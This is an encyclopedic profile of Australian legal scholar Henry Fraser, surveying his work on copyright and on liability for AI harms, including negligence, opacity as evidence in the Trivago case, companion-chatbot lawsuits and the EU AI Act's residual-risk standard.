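# Henry Fraser: Australian legal scholar of AI liability at QUT

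## Who is Henry Fraser, and how did he come to work on AI liability?

Henry Fraser is an Australian legal scholar who studies who should bear responsibility when artificial intelligence causes harm. He is a lecturer at the law school of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, where he teaches privacy, cybersecurity and technology law. He is also an associate investigator at the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which spans several universities and is funded by the Australian Research Council. The centre's profile, *Henry Fraser*, describes his subject as the fair and effective distribution of "risk, responsibility and liability" across complex digital supply chains. He was still at QUT in April 2026, when *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) discussed the regulation of companion chatbots, programs that people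 use as friends or romantic partners.

Accidents and compensation were not where he started. His doctorate was about copyright, and his work as a practising lawyer was mostly commercial.

### The Oxford thesis

Fraser completed a doctorate in law at Oxford in 2018. His thesis is almost certainly *Copyright and culture* (2018). Oxford's archive lists its author only as "Fraser, H", but the university and year match those in his QUT biography, *Dr Henry Fraser*, which also lists intellectual property as one of his specialisms.

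Fraser proposes judging copyright by its effect on the quality of a culture. The usual argument is that copyright gives authors and publishers an incentive, because without an exclusive right to sell copies they could not recover their costs, and the public would get fewer books, films and songs. Fraser argues that the empirical evidence does not support this, and that counting works misses much of what copyright does.

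One worry is that somebody must then decide which culture is good. Fraser calls this the risk of cultural paternalism and tries to avoid it by not judging the merit of individual works. He argues that the law should instead consider the conditions under which people create and use works. Those conditions should favour democratic deliberation and help people develop their capabilities, which he ties to autonomy.

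Three more concrete objectives help show whether the law is moving toward that goal. Inclusiveness is a fair and wide distribution of the power to communicate and shape culture. Diversity concerns the range of content and perspectives available to the public. Rigour means that authors and users should be able to engage seriously with the conventions of their medium, as a novelist does with those of the novel.

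Fraser argues that weaker copyright sometimes produces conditions that are worse on all three counts, although critics often say that copyright gets in the way of free expression. Online economies that run on the free sharing of content concentrate attention and wealth in few hands, which is bad for inclusiveness and diversity. The businesses that give the content away often make their money by monitoring what people read and view, which he thinks erodes autonomy and democracy. He does not think existing copyright law is optimal either, but he argues that removing restrictions on sharing will not by itself fix its problems.

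One drawback of the theory is that rigour is harder to measure than the number of works, since there is no agreed scale for it. A rule that spreads cultural power widely might also do little for serious engagement with a medium. Fraser claims only that his approach lets policymakers see the trade-offs in copyright more fully, as part of a wider policy on information and culture. That claim is fair, but policymakers still have to decide how to weigh those trade-offs.

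Fraser's later work on AI somewhat resembles his thesis. In both, he looks beyond the individual work or output to what produced it, which for AI is an arrangement of people and technology. The parallel is suggestive but weak, because the thesis is about culture rather than injury, the concern of negligence law.

### Practice, Treescribe and Lawpatch

Fraser has also spent a good part of his career as a practising lawyer, specialising in commercial law for technology businesses, intellectual property and privacy. He worked at a large, top-tier commercial firm and at "new law" practices, which staff, price or deliver their work differently from traditional firms.

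How long he practised is not quite clear. One QUT page credits him with "nearly a decade's experience", while the biography that dates his doctorate gives "more than 10 years". The page with the lower figure seems to be the more recent, since it also describes his postdoctoral post as finished. Neither page gives dates of employment. He continued to practise after he became a researcher. Australian Book Review's contributor page *Henry Fraser*, which has a review from October 2021, describes him as a research fellow who is "also a practising lawyer".

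Fraser co-founded Treescribe, a startup that made software for automating contracts, and held a minority stake in it. Such software typically drafts a contract from a lawyer's template and the user's answers to a series of questions. Patrick Brown, the lawyer who ran the practice Query Law, wrote Treescribe's code.

He was also a leading contributor to Lawpatch.org, a collection of open-source contract clauses for use in several jurisdictions. Lawyers usually reuse a clause by copying its text into a new document. With Lawpatch, the parties include a hyperlink to the clause in their contract and state that the clause forms part of their agreement. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. If it works, the linked words bind the parties as if they appeared in the contract itself.

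*Name this Contract Type* (Mitchell, 2020) shows how short a contract can become in this way, though its example comes from a different project. The example is a confidentiality agreement with a single operative sentence, in which the parties agree to the terms published at a web address. The rest contains only the details specific to the deal, such as its purpose, governing law, one-year duration and signatures.

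The technique saves a lot of reading when both sides already know and trust the standard clause. But as Mitchell noted about an online tool for arbitration clauses in *From Copy to Reference* (2022), a party that needs to see what it agreed to five years after signing may find that the site no longer responds, or that its language differs from the text the lawyers reviewed. A copied clause stays in the client's file, whereas anyone who relies on linked clauses needs a fixed version and a saved copy, and keeping that copy makes the technique less convenient.

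In July 2021, *Submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Measures for Consultation) Bill 2021* (Fraser and Brown, 2021) supported a plan to let Australian companies keep signing documents electronically after the pandemic. Fraser declared his stake in Treescribe. But he and Brown warned, from their own practice, that a complex deal can send many signing invitations to a client's inbox at once, and that a dishonest party could slip a new provision or even a whole extra document in among them. The client's lawyers often do not receive the invitations, so nobody makes a final check, and the signing software has no "undo". For the review due two years later, they suggested considering a rule that lawyers be copied in, or a warranty in each invitation that the text had not changed since both sides last reviewed it.

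The danger in that scenario comes from how the emails, the interface and the lawyer's absence combine, and it can arise even if the signing software works perfectly. Fraser later made a similar observation about AI.

### The move to QUT and ADM+S

By the date of that submission, 9 July 2021, Fraser was Research Fellow in Law, Accountability and Data Science at ADM+S. According to *2021 Annual Report Published* (Dela Cruz, 2022), 2021 was the centre's first full year of activity, and it was officially launched at RMIT University in Melbourne that December. Fraser therefore probably joined in late 2020 or the first half of 2021. His link with QUT is on record by October 2021, in the note to his review of Simon Chesterman's book *We, the Robots?*.

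The centre studies automated decision-making, which covers systems that make decisions about people or help others to make them. Fraser studied how civil liability, the branch of law under which one party compensates another, could encourage those who build and use such systems to behave responsibly. He wanted developers and deployers to know what the law already required of them, and people harmed by automated decisions to have a workable way to get redress. He also looked for where regulation would do the most good.

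Fraser first worked at QUT in the School of Communication, where QUT's *Dr Henry Fraser*, an undated staff profile whose latest listed publications are from 2022, lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow. He had moved to law by about the end of October 2024, when he signed an article as a member of the QUT School of Law about a week after news broke of the death of Sewell Seltzer III, a US teenager who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. Yet on 3 December a podcast episode, The Random Sample's *The Many Hands of AI* (2024), still introduced him as a research fellow. The two roles may have overlapped, or the podcast's biography may have been out of date. In *Henry Fraser*, his profile on the reference-management site Zotero, he calls himself both a law lecturer at QUT and a research fellow at ADM+S.

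Fraser is now an associate investigator and works with other ADM+S scholars on the centre's Regulatory Project, which examines how law and regulation should deal with automated decision-making. His interest has widened from how an injured person might sue to how the law can allocate, coordinate and enforce responsibility among the many firms behind a single product.

### Collaborators

A lawyer can do little of this work alone. Aaron Snoswell, who hosted the podcast, is a senior research fellow in AI accountability at QUT's Generative AI Lab, according to The Random Sample. He also helps lead a QUT programme on responsible data science and AI. In 2022, he and Rhyle Simcock, a legal researcher at QUT, wrote with Fraser about what happens in court when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its output.

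Nicolas Suzor is a law professor at QUT, best known for his work on how online platforms govern their users. He has written with Fraser about where to find fault when AI causes harm. José-Miguel Bello y Villarino studies AI regulation at the University of Sydney's law school and wrote with Fraser about how much risk the European Union's AI Act should tolerate.

Kimberlee Weatherall, also at Sydney, has worked with Fraser on submissions to government. Research Link Australia's *Kimberlee Weatherall* lists intellectual property law among her fields, which is where Fraser also started. For the 2026 paper on chatbots, he worked with two researchers from outside law, the social psychologist Jessica Szczuka of the University of Duisburg-Essen and the information systems researcher Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney.

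### Negligence, strict liability and the AI value chain

An ordinary traffic accident can illustrate the legal ideas on which Fraser's work depends. If a car that is driving itself runs into the back of another car, should the person in the driver's seat, the car maker or the software developer pay? Juan Diaz-Granados of Australian Catholic University has explored this case, as the university reports in *Who's at fault when AI is in the dock?*.

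Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a reasonably foreseeable risk, where the defendant owed a duty of care. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides negligence into four elements, focusing on US law, and the outline is much the same in Australia.

If the driver in front sues the software developer, she must first show that the developer owed her a duty to take care. She must then show that the developer breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable developer would have done, perhaps by releasing the braking software without testing it on wet roads. That failure must have caused the collision, so her claim is likely to fail if the car would have hit her anyway. She must also have suffered actual harm. Finally, a reasonable person in the developer's position must have been able to foresee that kind of danger,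 though not necessarily this particular crash.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. The law firm KWM gives the example of a wild animal's owner, who is liable for any injury the animal causes, and notes that some academics would treat the owners of AI systems the same way. Under that rule, the owner of the self-driving car would pay for the crash no matter how well he had maintained the car. Some product liability laws already apply without fault, but other current theories of liability often require it, as Monash Lens' *The rise of the ‘machine defendant’* points out.

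Strict liability helps the injured driver because she no longer has to reconstruct what went on inside a software company. The objection is that a firm that tested its product thoroughly pays the same for a given crash as one that barely tested at all. Defenders of strict liability can answer that the thorough firm should have fewer crashes to pay for. Diaz-Granados worries instead that heavy penalties on systems built for the common good would punish innovation.

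Either way, someone has to pick the defendant, and with AI there may be many candidates. The AI value chain is all the parties who contribute to an AI system in use. For the self-driving car, it might include a company that supplied road images, another that trained the model, the manufacturer that built the model into the vehicle and a fleet operator that put the vehicle on the road. It also includes the person in the driver's seat.

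The length of the chain makes negligence hard to prove. In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser writes that no one foresees or controls what an AI system does in the way a car manufacturer controls an airbag. An output results from the interaction of training data, model parameters, other companies' software, the user and the surroundings, and it is often impossible to trace an accident to one technical cause. The injured driver may therefore struggle to prove breach and causation, two of the things a negligence claim requires.

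Fraser does not accept that such harms are therefore unforeseeable. He thinks the sources of risk that are easiest to address are dangerous situations whose features people often control. For the car, that would mean asking who allowed the software to take over in heavy rain, or who approved advertising that told drivers they could stop watching the road.

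## How does he think fault for AI harms can be found and proved?

A court needs evidence of what an AI system did before it can decide whether anyone was careless with it. Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell worked on this problem in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*, a paper for the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. By 2025, he and Suzor had moved on to the question of whose carelessness the court should look for.

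### Proving what the system did

AI opacity is the difficulty of finding out how and why an AI system produced a given output. Some of it arises because manufacturers prefer to keep the details of their systems secret, but courts have procedures for weighing a company's commercial interests against what the other side needs to see. The rest would remain even after full disclosure. Tesla's Autopilot relies on deep neural networks, and Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock point out in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) that even the developers of such networks can never be entirely sure how one arrives at a result.

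Researchers in explainable AI try to make these systems understandable, either by building them differently or by generating explanations afterwards. In a well-known example, an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and an explanation method showed that it had relied on the snow in the background.

That finding helps an engineer but may not help someone who is suing. According to Dela Cruz's summary (2022, *ACM FAccT 2022*), the FAccT paper argues that an explanation has to fit the elements of the claim, meaning the specific facts the claimant must prove. The paper matches explanation methods to the elements of claims for misleading conduct, negligence and product liability for safety defects.

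Suppose a car's software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow because the road is wet. If she sues in negligence, proof that the wet road caused the error helps to show a lack of care only if a careful developer would have tested for that problem. The same proof helps her more in a claim over a safety defect, which depends on how safe the car was, regardless of how much care its maker took.

The paper starts from *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), a Federal Court of Australia case about hotel prices. Trivago's advertisements promised to find people's ideal hotel "for the best price", and its website showed one offer for each hotel in large green type. The commission (ACCC), Australia's consumer regulator, alleged that Trivago chose that offer mainly by how much the booking site would pay per click. Trivago replied that the room price mattered more. The court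 therefore needed evidence about which factors most influenced the algorithm's ranking.

Each side called a computer science expert, and the two disagreed about whether the fee or the price mattered more in Trivago's algorithm. Bajanov, for the ACCC, had data for three dates and four cities but did not at first have the algorithm's weights. Bajanov trained a second model to predict which offer would win the top position, and found that the fee had a relative importance of 53–59% and the price no more than 1%. Parkes, for Trivago, had the weights and varied the inputs to see how the winner changed. Parkes put the relative importance of the price at 45.5–60% and the fee at 33.8–44.8%.

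Parkes explained the gap with an analogy. If all the apartments in a neighbourhood rent for about the same amount, natural light will appear to matter more than rent in a statistical comparison, even though a landlord who asked for much higher rent would get no visitors.

Justice Moshinsky did not have to choose between the two methods, because the experts used them to answer different questions and the fee was a very significant factor under both. The experts also agreed that the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The judge found that Trivago had misled consumers, and in April 2022 the court ordered the company to pay $44.7 million in penalties.

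Court procedure did much to reveal how Trivago's ranking worked. The court set disclosure rules that protected Trivago's intellectual property. The experts wrote a joint report on where they agreed and disagreed, then gave evidence together in closed court. But one ingredient of the ranking, a score for each booking site's landing page, stayed obscure. Neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated it, and Trivago called none of its employees as witnesses. The judge refused to accept the company's description of the score, so the obscurity hurt Trivago, which held the information.

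Snoswell and colleagues find the case encouraging, though they warn that such evidence needs deep technical expertise and will probably be expensive. Most accident victims will also have a harder case than the ACCC did. The ACCC is a public regulator, and it had demanded figures from Trivago well before the trial. It had to prove only that Trivago's conduct was misleading, not careless, and it could do so with averages over many listings. A pedestrian has to explain a single collision. Parkes's method comes closer to what the pedestrian needs, because it estimates what would have happened if something had been different. But it could show a court only how rain affected the car's output, not whether better testing would have prevented the crash.

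Explanation techniques do not seem to have made much progress as evidence since then. Later in 2022, *Liability regimes in the age of AI* predicted that opacity would remain one of the most critical obstacles for victims trying to prove causation, despite efforts to make systems interpretable or explain them afterwards. Australian courts have had few chances to test that prediction. Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed twenty litigators, advocates and scholars for *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, and reported that few significant cases about automated decisions had reached the courts. They still called the literature on evidence and procedure in such cases "emerging". Explanation evidence therefore has a good Australian precedent in consumer law but apparently none yet in negligence. More cases may be coming, since Allens' *The evolving impact of AI and digital infrastructure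 on private litigation risk* (2026) expects the private lawsuits already common in the US to develop in Australia too.

### From errors to hazards

A claimant would need much less of this evidence if she did not have to explain the output at all. The 2022 article on self-driving cars hinted at this with an analogy to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the foundation of modern negligence law, in which a woman found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. According to the article, the court found the manufacturer negligent because his bottling process was unsafe, though nobody expected him to predict how snails behave. In fact, the House of Lords decided only that a manufacturer could owe the drinker a duty of care, and the case settled before anyone proved carelessness. The analogy still holds, because a trial would have been about how the factory washed, stored and inspected its bottles.

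Fraser and Suzor develop this into a general theory in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025). They start from the problem that negligence is difficult to apply to a long AI value chain. If no company can foresee the particular sentence or steering decision that will hurt someone, it is hard to say what precaution each should have taken, and each can blame the others for the output.

These difficulties are greatest when the law looks for an error, meaning a specific abnormal output with a distinct technical cause. Fraser and Suzor suggest looking instead for a hazard, which they define as a set of socio-technical conditions (involving technology, people and organisations) that can lead to harm.

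They take the idea from system safety, an engineering approach that looks for the causes of accidents in the whole system, not only in faulty parts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which credits the engineer Nancy Leveson as a pioneer of the field, argues that design choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. The analysis must also cover the system's context of use, the people it affects and the institutions around it. A model that passes every test can still be dangerous if a company sells it for a purpose it isn't suited to.

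*Locating fault for AI harms* names three main risk factors. System affordances are what a system lets people do, such as taking their hands off the wheel. The context of use includes who the users are and where they are. Organisational arrangements cover how the companies involved divide up work and authority, such as who can delay a release when testers find a problem.

Each factor changes what a company can foresee. For example, a developer might license a general-purpose language model to a business that sells virtual companions. The developer can foresee that some people will become attached to a system that talks, but it may not know, as the business does, that the companions are advertised to lonely teenagers. Reasonable care would therefore differ between them. The developer could test how the model responds to talk of self-harm and restrict what licensees may do with it, while the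 business could change its advertising, check ages and watch for signs of distress.

The theory also changes the evidence that a claimant needs. She can rely on test reports, marketing plans, complaints and internal emails, which courts handle routinely. The companies still hold those documents, so secrecy remains an obstacle, but courts know how to deal with secrecy, unlike the rest of the opacity problem. Causation becomes somewhat easier to prove because she no longer has to trace her injury through the model's parameters, but she must still show that it would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken the missing precaution.

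### Companion chatbots

In his 2025 article on using existing law, Fraser applies this way of thinking to companion chatbots. Several users became emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which encouraged them to harm themselves or others, and they acted on that encouragement. If the law treats the fatal message as the error, the provider can argue that it didn't write the message and could not have predicted it.

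Fraser looks at what the provider knew and chose to do. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute personality and sentience to even very simple chatbots, and so come to trust them and grow attached. A provider that sells emotional attachment can hardly claim to be surprised when users become dependent. Some providers marketed AI companions directly to people with mental ill-health, an advertising choice that needs no technical explanation. They also made companions available to children, and a court could ask how much it would have cost to check users' ages.

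The personas are perhaps the clearest example of an affordance. Users could pick a "possessive girlfriend" or a character described as "cruel, brutal, psychopathic", or write their own with few restrictions. The company chose to offer these options, and a claimant could argue that a reasonable provider would have left such characters out, or at least kept them away from the vulnerable people it was advertising to.

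Each of these choices could support an allegation of breach, and together they support it more strongly. A cruel persona may be harmless fiction for most adults, but it is a hazard in Fraser's sense when a service that advertises itself as a comfort offers it to a depressed fifteen-year-old, even if the software works as its designers intended.

Fraser points to a US lawsuit that takes this approach. The claimant alleged negligence and defective product design after a chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager to commit suicide. The claims included failure to warn of risks, negligent marketing and negligent provision of mental health services. Fraser does not name the case, but it is almost certainly *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Seltzer III's mother brought in Florida after his death.

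That case is unlikely to settle the law. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on US negligence law, cites a May 2025 order in *Garcia* as a sign that courts are increasingly open to treating AI systems as products. But Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter and not a strong source, reports that Character.AI and Google settled several such claims in early 2026. It does not list them, though Garcia's appears to have been among them. If so, no jury will decide whether the marketing or the design of the personas was careless.

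Something similar happened with Robodebt, the Australian government's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. The government agreed to repay more than $751 million, but Fraser and Stardust note that the case settled and the judge's orders produced no binding law. Settlements compensate people and may frighten other companies, but the next claimant still faces the same legal questions.

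Causation would have been hard to prove at trial in any case. A defendant can point to illness, family troubles and the user's own decision. Fraser's approach partly addresses this, because self-harm by a dependent user is the danger that made the product hazardous. A court would still have to decide, as a question of fact, whether a warning or an age check would have saved a particular person.

### Fault or strict liability?

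Fraser's reasons for working with negligence are partly practical. The litigators he and Stardust interviewed liked it because successful claims bring damages, which attracts lawyers and funders, and because judges have adapted it to new technology before. It also doesn't require proof of the defendant's intent. One lawyer who had worked with Indigenous communities found it easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist. Fraser and Stardust concede that the law is poorly suited to collective harms such as pervasive surveillance, where no single person has a large and obvious injury.

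Others also think existing law can be extended to cover AI harms. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a UK legal taskforce expects tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to extend to AI incrementally. Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, the use of negligence law for companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run.

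Other scholars prefer strict liability. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue argued for a version under which manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems. Injured people would claim set benefits under a US federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, and could not sue for injuries it covered.

Logue's argument depends on three conditions. The business must be the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply, and it must respond to liability. Consumers must have little incentive to avoid risky products, which Logue thinks is true partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for using AI. The remaining accidents must be scattered enough to insure. Financial advice does not meet the last condition, because a market crash hits everybody at once, and Logue would leave it to existing tort and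 fiduciary rules.

Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many of them already have health insurance. If the company's insurer must cover the same injuries, consumers pay for the extra cover through higher prices and may end up worse off even if products become safer. The objection is strongest where people rely on private health insurance. It may be weaker in Australia, where the public system pays for much of people's medical treatment.

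According to Geistfeld, many tort scholars favour strict liability because they expect opacity to make negligence infeasible to prove in most cases. That reason is much weaker if, as *Locating fault for AI harms* argues, a claimant can prove carelessness from marketing plans and test records. But Logue's argument would hold even if fault were easy to prove, because it concerns who can prevent accidents and insure against them. So the theory makes a good case that negligence can work for AI harms, but not that it works better than strict liability.

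One regime may not suit every kind of AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the application and the harm. According to the Australian Catholic University, Diaz-Granados wants courts to re-examine fault, foreseeability and causation, and would sort AI systems into four zones by their private and public risks and benefits. The choice is difficult. With companion chatbots, for example, a no-fault scheme might pay a bereaved family sooner, but nobody would have to examine why a company offered a cruel persona to a child.

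### Which precaution was missing?

Almost any injury is foreseeable if described broadly enough. "Users may come to emotional harm" fits nearly every chatbot accident, but a court can't use it to decide whether the provider should have checked ages, dropped some personas, shortened conversations or kept the product off the market. If claimants could win with such a broad description, negligence would in effect become strict liability.

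Abungu expects the two sides to disagree about how generally to describe the risk. In one of his examples, an AI agent that controls household devices turns on a stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The resident will describe the risk broadly, as a malfunction that injures someone. The developer will describe the particular chain of events, which nobody had seen before.

Abungu proposes that courts use different levels of detail at different stages. When deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care, a court should accept broad categories of harm, such as physical injury from malfunction or misuse. It should examine the facts closely when it considers breach and proximate cause, which concerns whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness. He justifies the broad approach to duty by arguing that opacity results from developers' own choices, since they often prefer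 performance to interpretability. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* calls opacity an intrinsic feature of certain systems, which would make his argument weaker for those systems.

Abungu's division fits Fraser and Suzor's theory well, although Abungu writes about US law and focuses mainly on developers, while Fraser and Suzor spread responsibility along the whole chain. A claimant who describes the hazard broadly can overcome the objection that nobody foresaw the harm, but she then has to name a precaution.

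Engineers have a method that could help her. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted System Theoretic Process Analysis, a system safety technique, and tried it on three AI case studies, from a simple linear regression to a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots. An analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. For each control, the analyst asks what happens if it is missing, mistaken, late or cut short. For a companion chatbot, one control might be the rule that sends a user who mentions suicide to a human helpline. The analyst would ask whether the rule still works inside a role-play, and who finds out if it fails. A claimant's lawyer could put those questions to a witness.

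The method produces a list of possible precautions, and a court must still decide which a reasonable company would have taken. Some may be easy to agree on. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that failing to do rigorous adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, would be strong evidence of breach. It also treats easily bypassed safeguards as an unreasonable design choice where sturdier ones were feasible. Banning dark romance for adults would be much more contentious, because many users want that content and come to no harm.

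Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that the parties who could learn to foresee it, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. A company that never looks for hazards can later say sincerely that it did not know of any. Negligence law can deal with that excuse because the standard is what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and a court could treat the failure to look as careless in itself.

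## How much risk reduction does he think the law should demand?

A company that looks for hazards will usually find more precautions than it can afford to take, so the law has to set the point at which it may stop. Fraser studied this problem in European regulation before he wrote about locating fault. In 2021 he and Bello y Villarino wrote a working paper, *Where Residual Risks Reside*, on one paragraph of the European Union's planned AI Act. They believed they were the first to examine the paragraph in detail. The working paper grew into a journal article, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), in which they argued that the law should require reasonable precautions, with a strong bias towards safety, but should not require companies to reduce every risk as far as possible.

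### The draft rule

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published its draft of the Act in April 2021. The draft would have banned a few kinds of AI, such as manipulative systems, and left most others almost unregulated. A middle group, called "high-risk" systems, included those that affect people's access to education, jobs and essential services. Companies could sell these if they met certain requirements, including risk management under Article 9.

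Draft Article 9(4) required a company to bring residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, to a level "judged acceptable". This applied to the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole, under both the intended use and misuse the company could reasonably foresee. The company first had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP) through design and development. For risks it could not eliminate, it had to add other controls where appropriate. It also had to tell users about the remaining risks and, where appropriate, train them.

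Taken literally, AFAP is a very strict standard, because a developer can always run one more test. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought it left no room for considering cost. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's promise to impose only the minimum requirements needed to deal with AI's risks.

The European Parliament proposed different wording in June 2023. Residual risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and companies would have to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". They would look only for reasonably foreseeable risks, weigh precautions against the system's potential benefits, and involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had suggested limiting Article 9 to the risks "most likely to occur". The two scholars thought this might be too narrow, and it could have excluded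 rare accidents that do enormous damage.

### What happened with medical devices

The Commission had taken the AFAP wording from EU law on medical devices, where companies already had years of experience with it. Device makers manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971. An earlier version treated AFAP as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets companies skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission objected in 2010, and the standards body ISO then worked with it on a clarification for Europe. The clarification, published in 2012, required makers to reduce all risks AFAP "without there being room for economic considerations".

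The organisations that certify medical devices reported that they no longer knew when a maker had reduced risk enough to sell a device. Some consultants advised their clients to keep considering costs but to record them elsewhere. One trade magazine said that anyone who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk "should create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino see this as concealment. They conclude that a rule against weighing costs is a poor way to make AI trustworthy because it encourages companies to hide the weighing.

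This evidence, a position paper by the certifiers and some industry commentary, is suggestive but thin. It doesn't show whether devices became safer, more expensive or slower to reach patients. A separate document about business risk might also be ordinary record-keeping. The certifiers' complaint is the most persuasive part, since they had to apply the rule to real products.

In practice, device makers can stop at the "state of the art", because assessors accept state-of-the-art precautions as evidence that a maker has reduced risks as far as possible. The article predicted the same for AI, because the draft Act required companies to take account of the state of the art, including as reflected in technical standards. But the Commission's definition left unclear whether the standards should follow the state of the art or determine it.

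If the phrase means good industry practice, large technology companies will have a lot of influence over it. The article's example is Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to avoid losing out to OpenAI. The two scholars acknowledge that Google may have been too cautious before, but they worry that a decision made for commercial reasons could help set the level of risk the public must bear.

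Current EU law on medical devices is less strict than this history suggests. It defines AFAP as reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Reducing its power below the effective level would make it less dangerous but also useless, so the maker doesn't have to do that. The Commission left this definition out of the draft AI Act. Fraser and Bello y Villarino could not tell why, but inferred that the Commission wanted a narrower reading.

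### What counts as reasonable?

They look to negligence law for a better limit on how much risk reduction to require. Common law courts consider four factors when deciding whether a precaution was reasonable: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what the precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would save many lives but leave cars with little use.

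If an AI system does little good and remains dangerous after its developer has done everything possible to make it safe, its risks are not reasonably acceptable and it should stay off the market. Some risks, however, are too small to justify any precaution. New South Wales law, for example, does not require people to guard against insignificant risks.

The US judge Learned Hand turned the first three factors into an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. The article cites the case but does not set out the inequality. A defendant who omitted a precaution was careless if

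B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only have made the harm less likely, one compares B with the amount by which it would have lowered P × L.

In a short summary with the same title as the article, Fraser (2023) asks readers to imagine developing a system to evaluate university applications across Europe. He gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the system handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 400 candidates, often because it misreads unfamiliar school transcripts. P is then 0.004. If each wrongful rejection causes €5,000 of harm, P × L is €20 per applicant, or €2 million a year.

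The developer considers three precautions, each added to the one before. Suppose also that a cost is grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the harm avoided.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Wrongful rejections avoided | Harm avoided | Carroll Towing | ALARP | Literal AFAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the system on transcripts from every EU country | €300,000 | 200 | €1,000,000 | Required | Required | Required |
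| Retest and correct it before each admissions round | €1,200,000 | 150 | €750,000 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Build a separate model for each university | €6,000,000 | 40 | €200,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |

The second precaution, retesting, costs 1.6 times as much as the harm it avoids, so the developer may skip it under the Carroll Towing inequality. Under ALARP the developer must retest, because 1.6 is well below three. Separate models cost thirty times as much as the harm they avoid, and only a literal AFAP rule would require them. A developer that follows ALARP would therefore still reject 50 good candidates a year, and somebody has to judge whether that residual risk is acceptable.

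The fourth factor can change the answer again. Suppose retesting delays every offer by three weeks, which costs applicants €1.5 million in missed housing and lost places elsewhere. The total burden rises to €2.7 million, 3.6 times the harm avoided, so the developer may skip retesting even under ALARP.

### Who decides what a wrongful rejection is worth?

Much of that calculation depends on the assumed €5,000 of harm per wrongful rejection. If the harm is €10,000, retesting avoids €1.5 million of harm a year, and without the delay even the Carroll Towing inequality requires it. If most of the rejected candidates belong to one ethnic group, the harm includes discrimination, which has no market price. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that courts rarely do such calculations precisely. Courts mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the precautions and the risk.

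Still, the two scholars call it a strong objection that engineers would be making these value judgements before anyone has used the system. Judges find such judgements hard too, and some critics think the "reasonable person" only disguises a judge's own preferences. But judges at least have constitutional authority to weigh people's rights against each other, which a software company lacks. The company also saves money whenever it resolves a doubt by doing less.

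A rule that lets companies take costs into account also seems to conflict with the EU's precautionary principle, which favours caution when the risks of a new technology are uncertain. In 2020 the European Parliament called for the "utmost precaution" with automated decisions in justice and law enforcement. An advantage of AFAP is that it signals that regulators will not tolerate reckless companies, which might discourage some selfish cost-cutting.

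Part of the reply is that AFAP still requires value judgements. Companies have to stop reducing risk at some point, and AFAP leaves the decision about where to technical standards bodies and the existing practices of large companies. Most members of these bodies are industry insiders, who usually have little experience with human rights.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino would give safety more weight than cost, to counter commercial bias and meet the need for precaution. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a possible compromise between the Commission and Parliament because it does this and risk managers already understand it. On some versions of the test, the greater the risk, the more disproportionate the cost of reducing it must be before a company can refuse to pay. They think this suits AI because some of its possible harms are very unlikely but very grave.

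That is a good reason to prefer ALARP to an even balance, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of bias. The probability of a rare disaster is the hardest number to estimate, and a company that wants to avoid an expensive precaution can choose a low estimate. It would help if someone outside the company had a say in the judgement.

The article proposes two ways to arrange that. Regulators with political legitimacy, such as the AI Office that Parliament wanted to create, should give detailed guidance on which risks are acceptable. People affected by the systems should also have a say in individual judgements and in writing technical standards. For the admissions system, student unions and disability groups could help decide how serious a wrongful rejection is.

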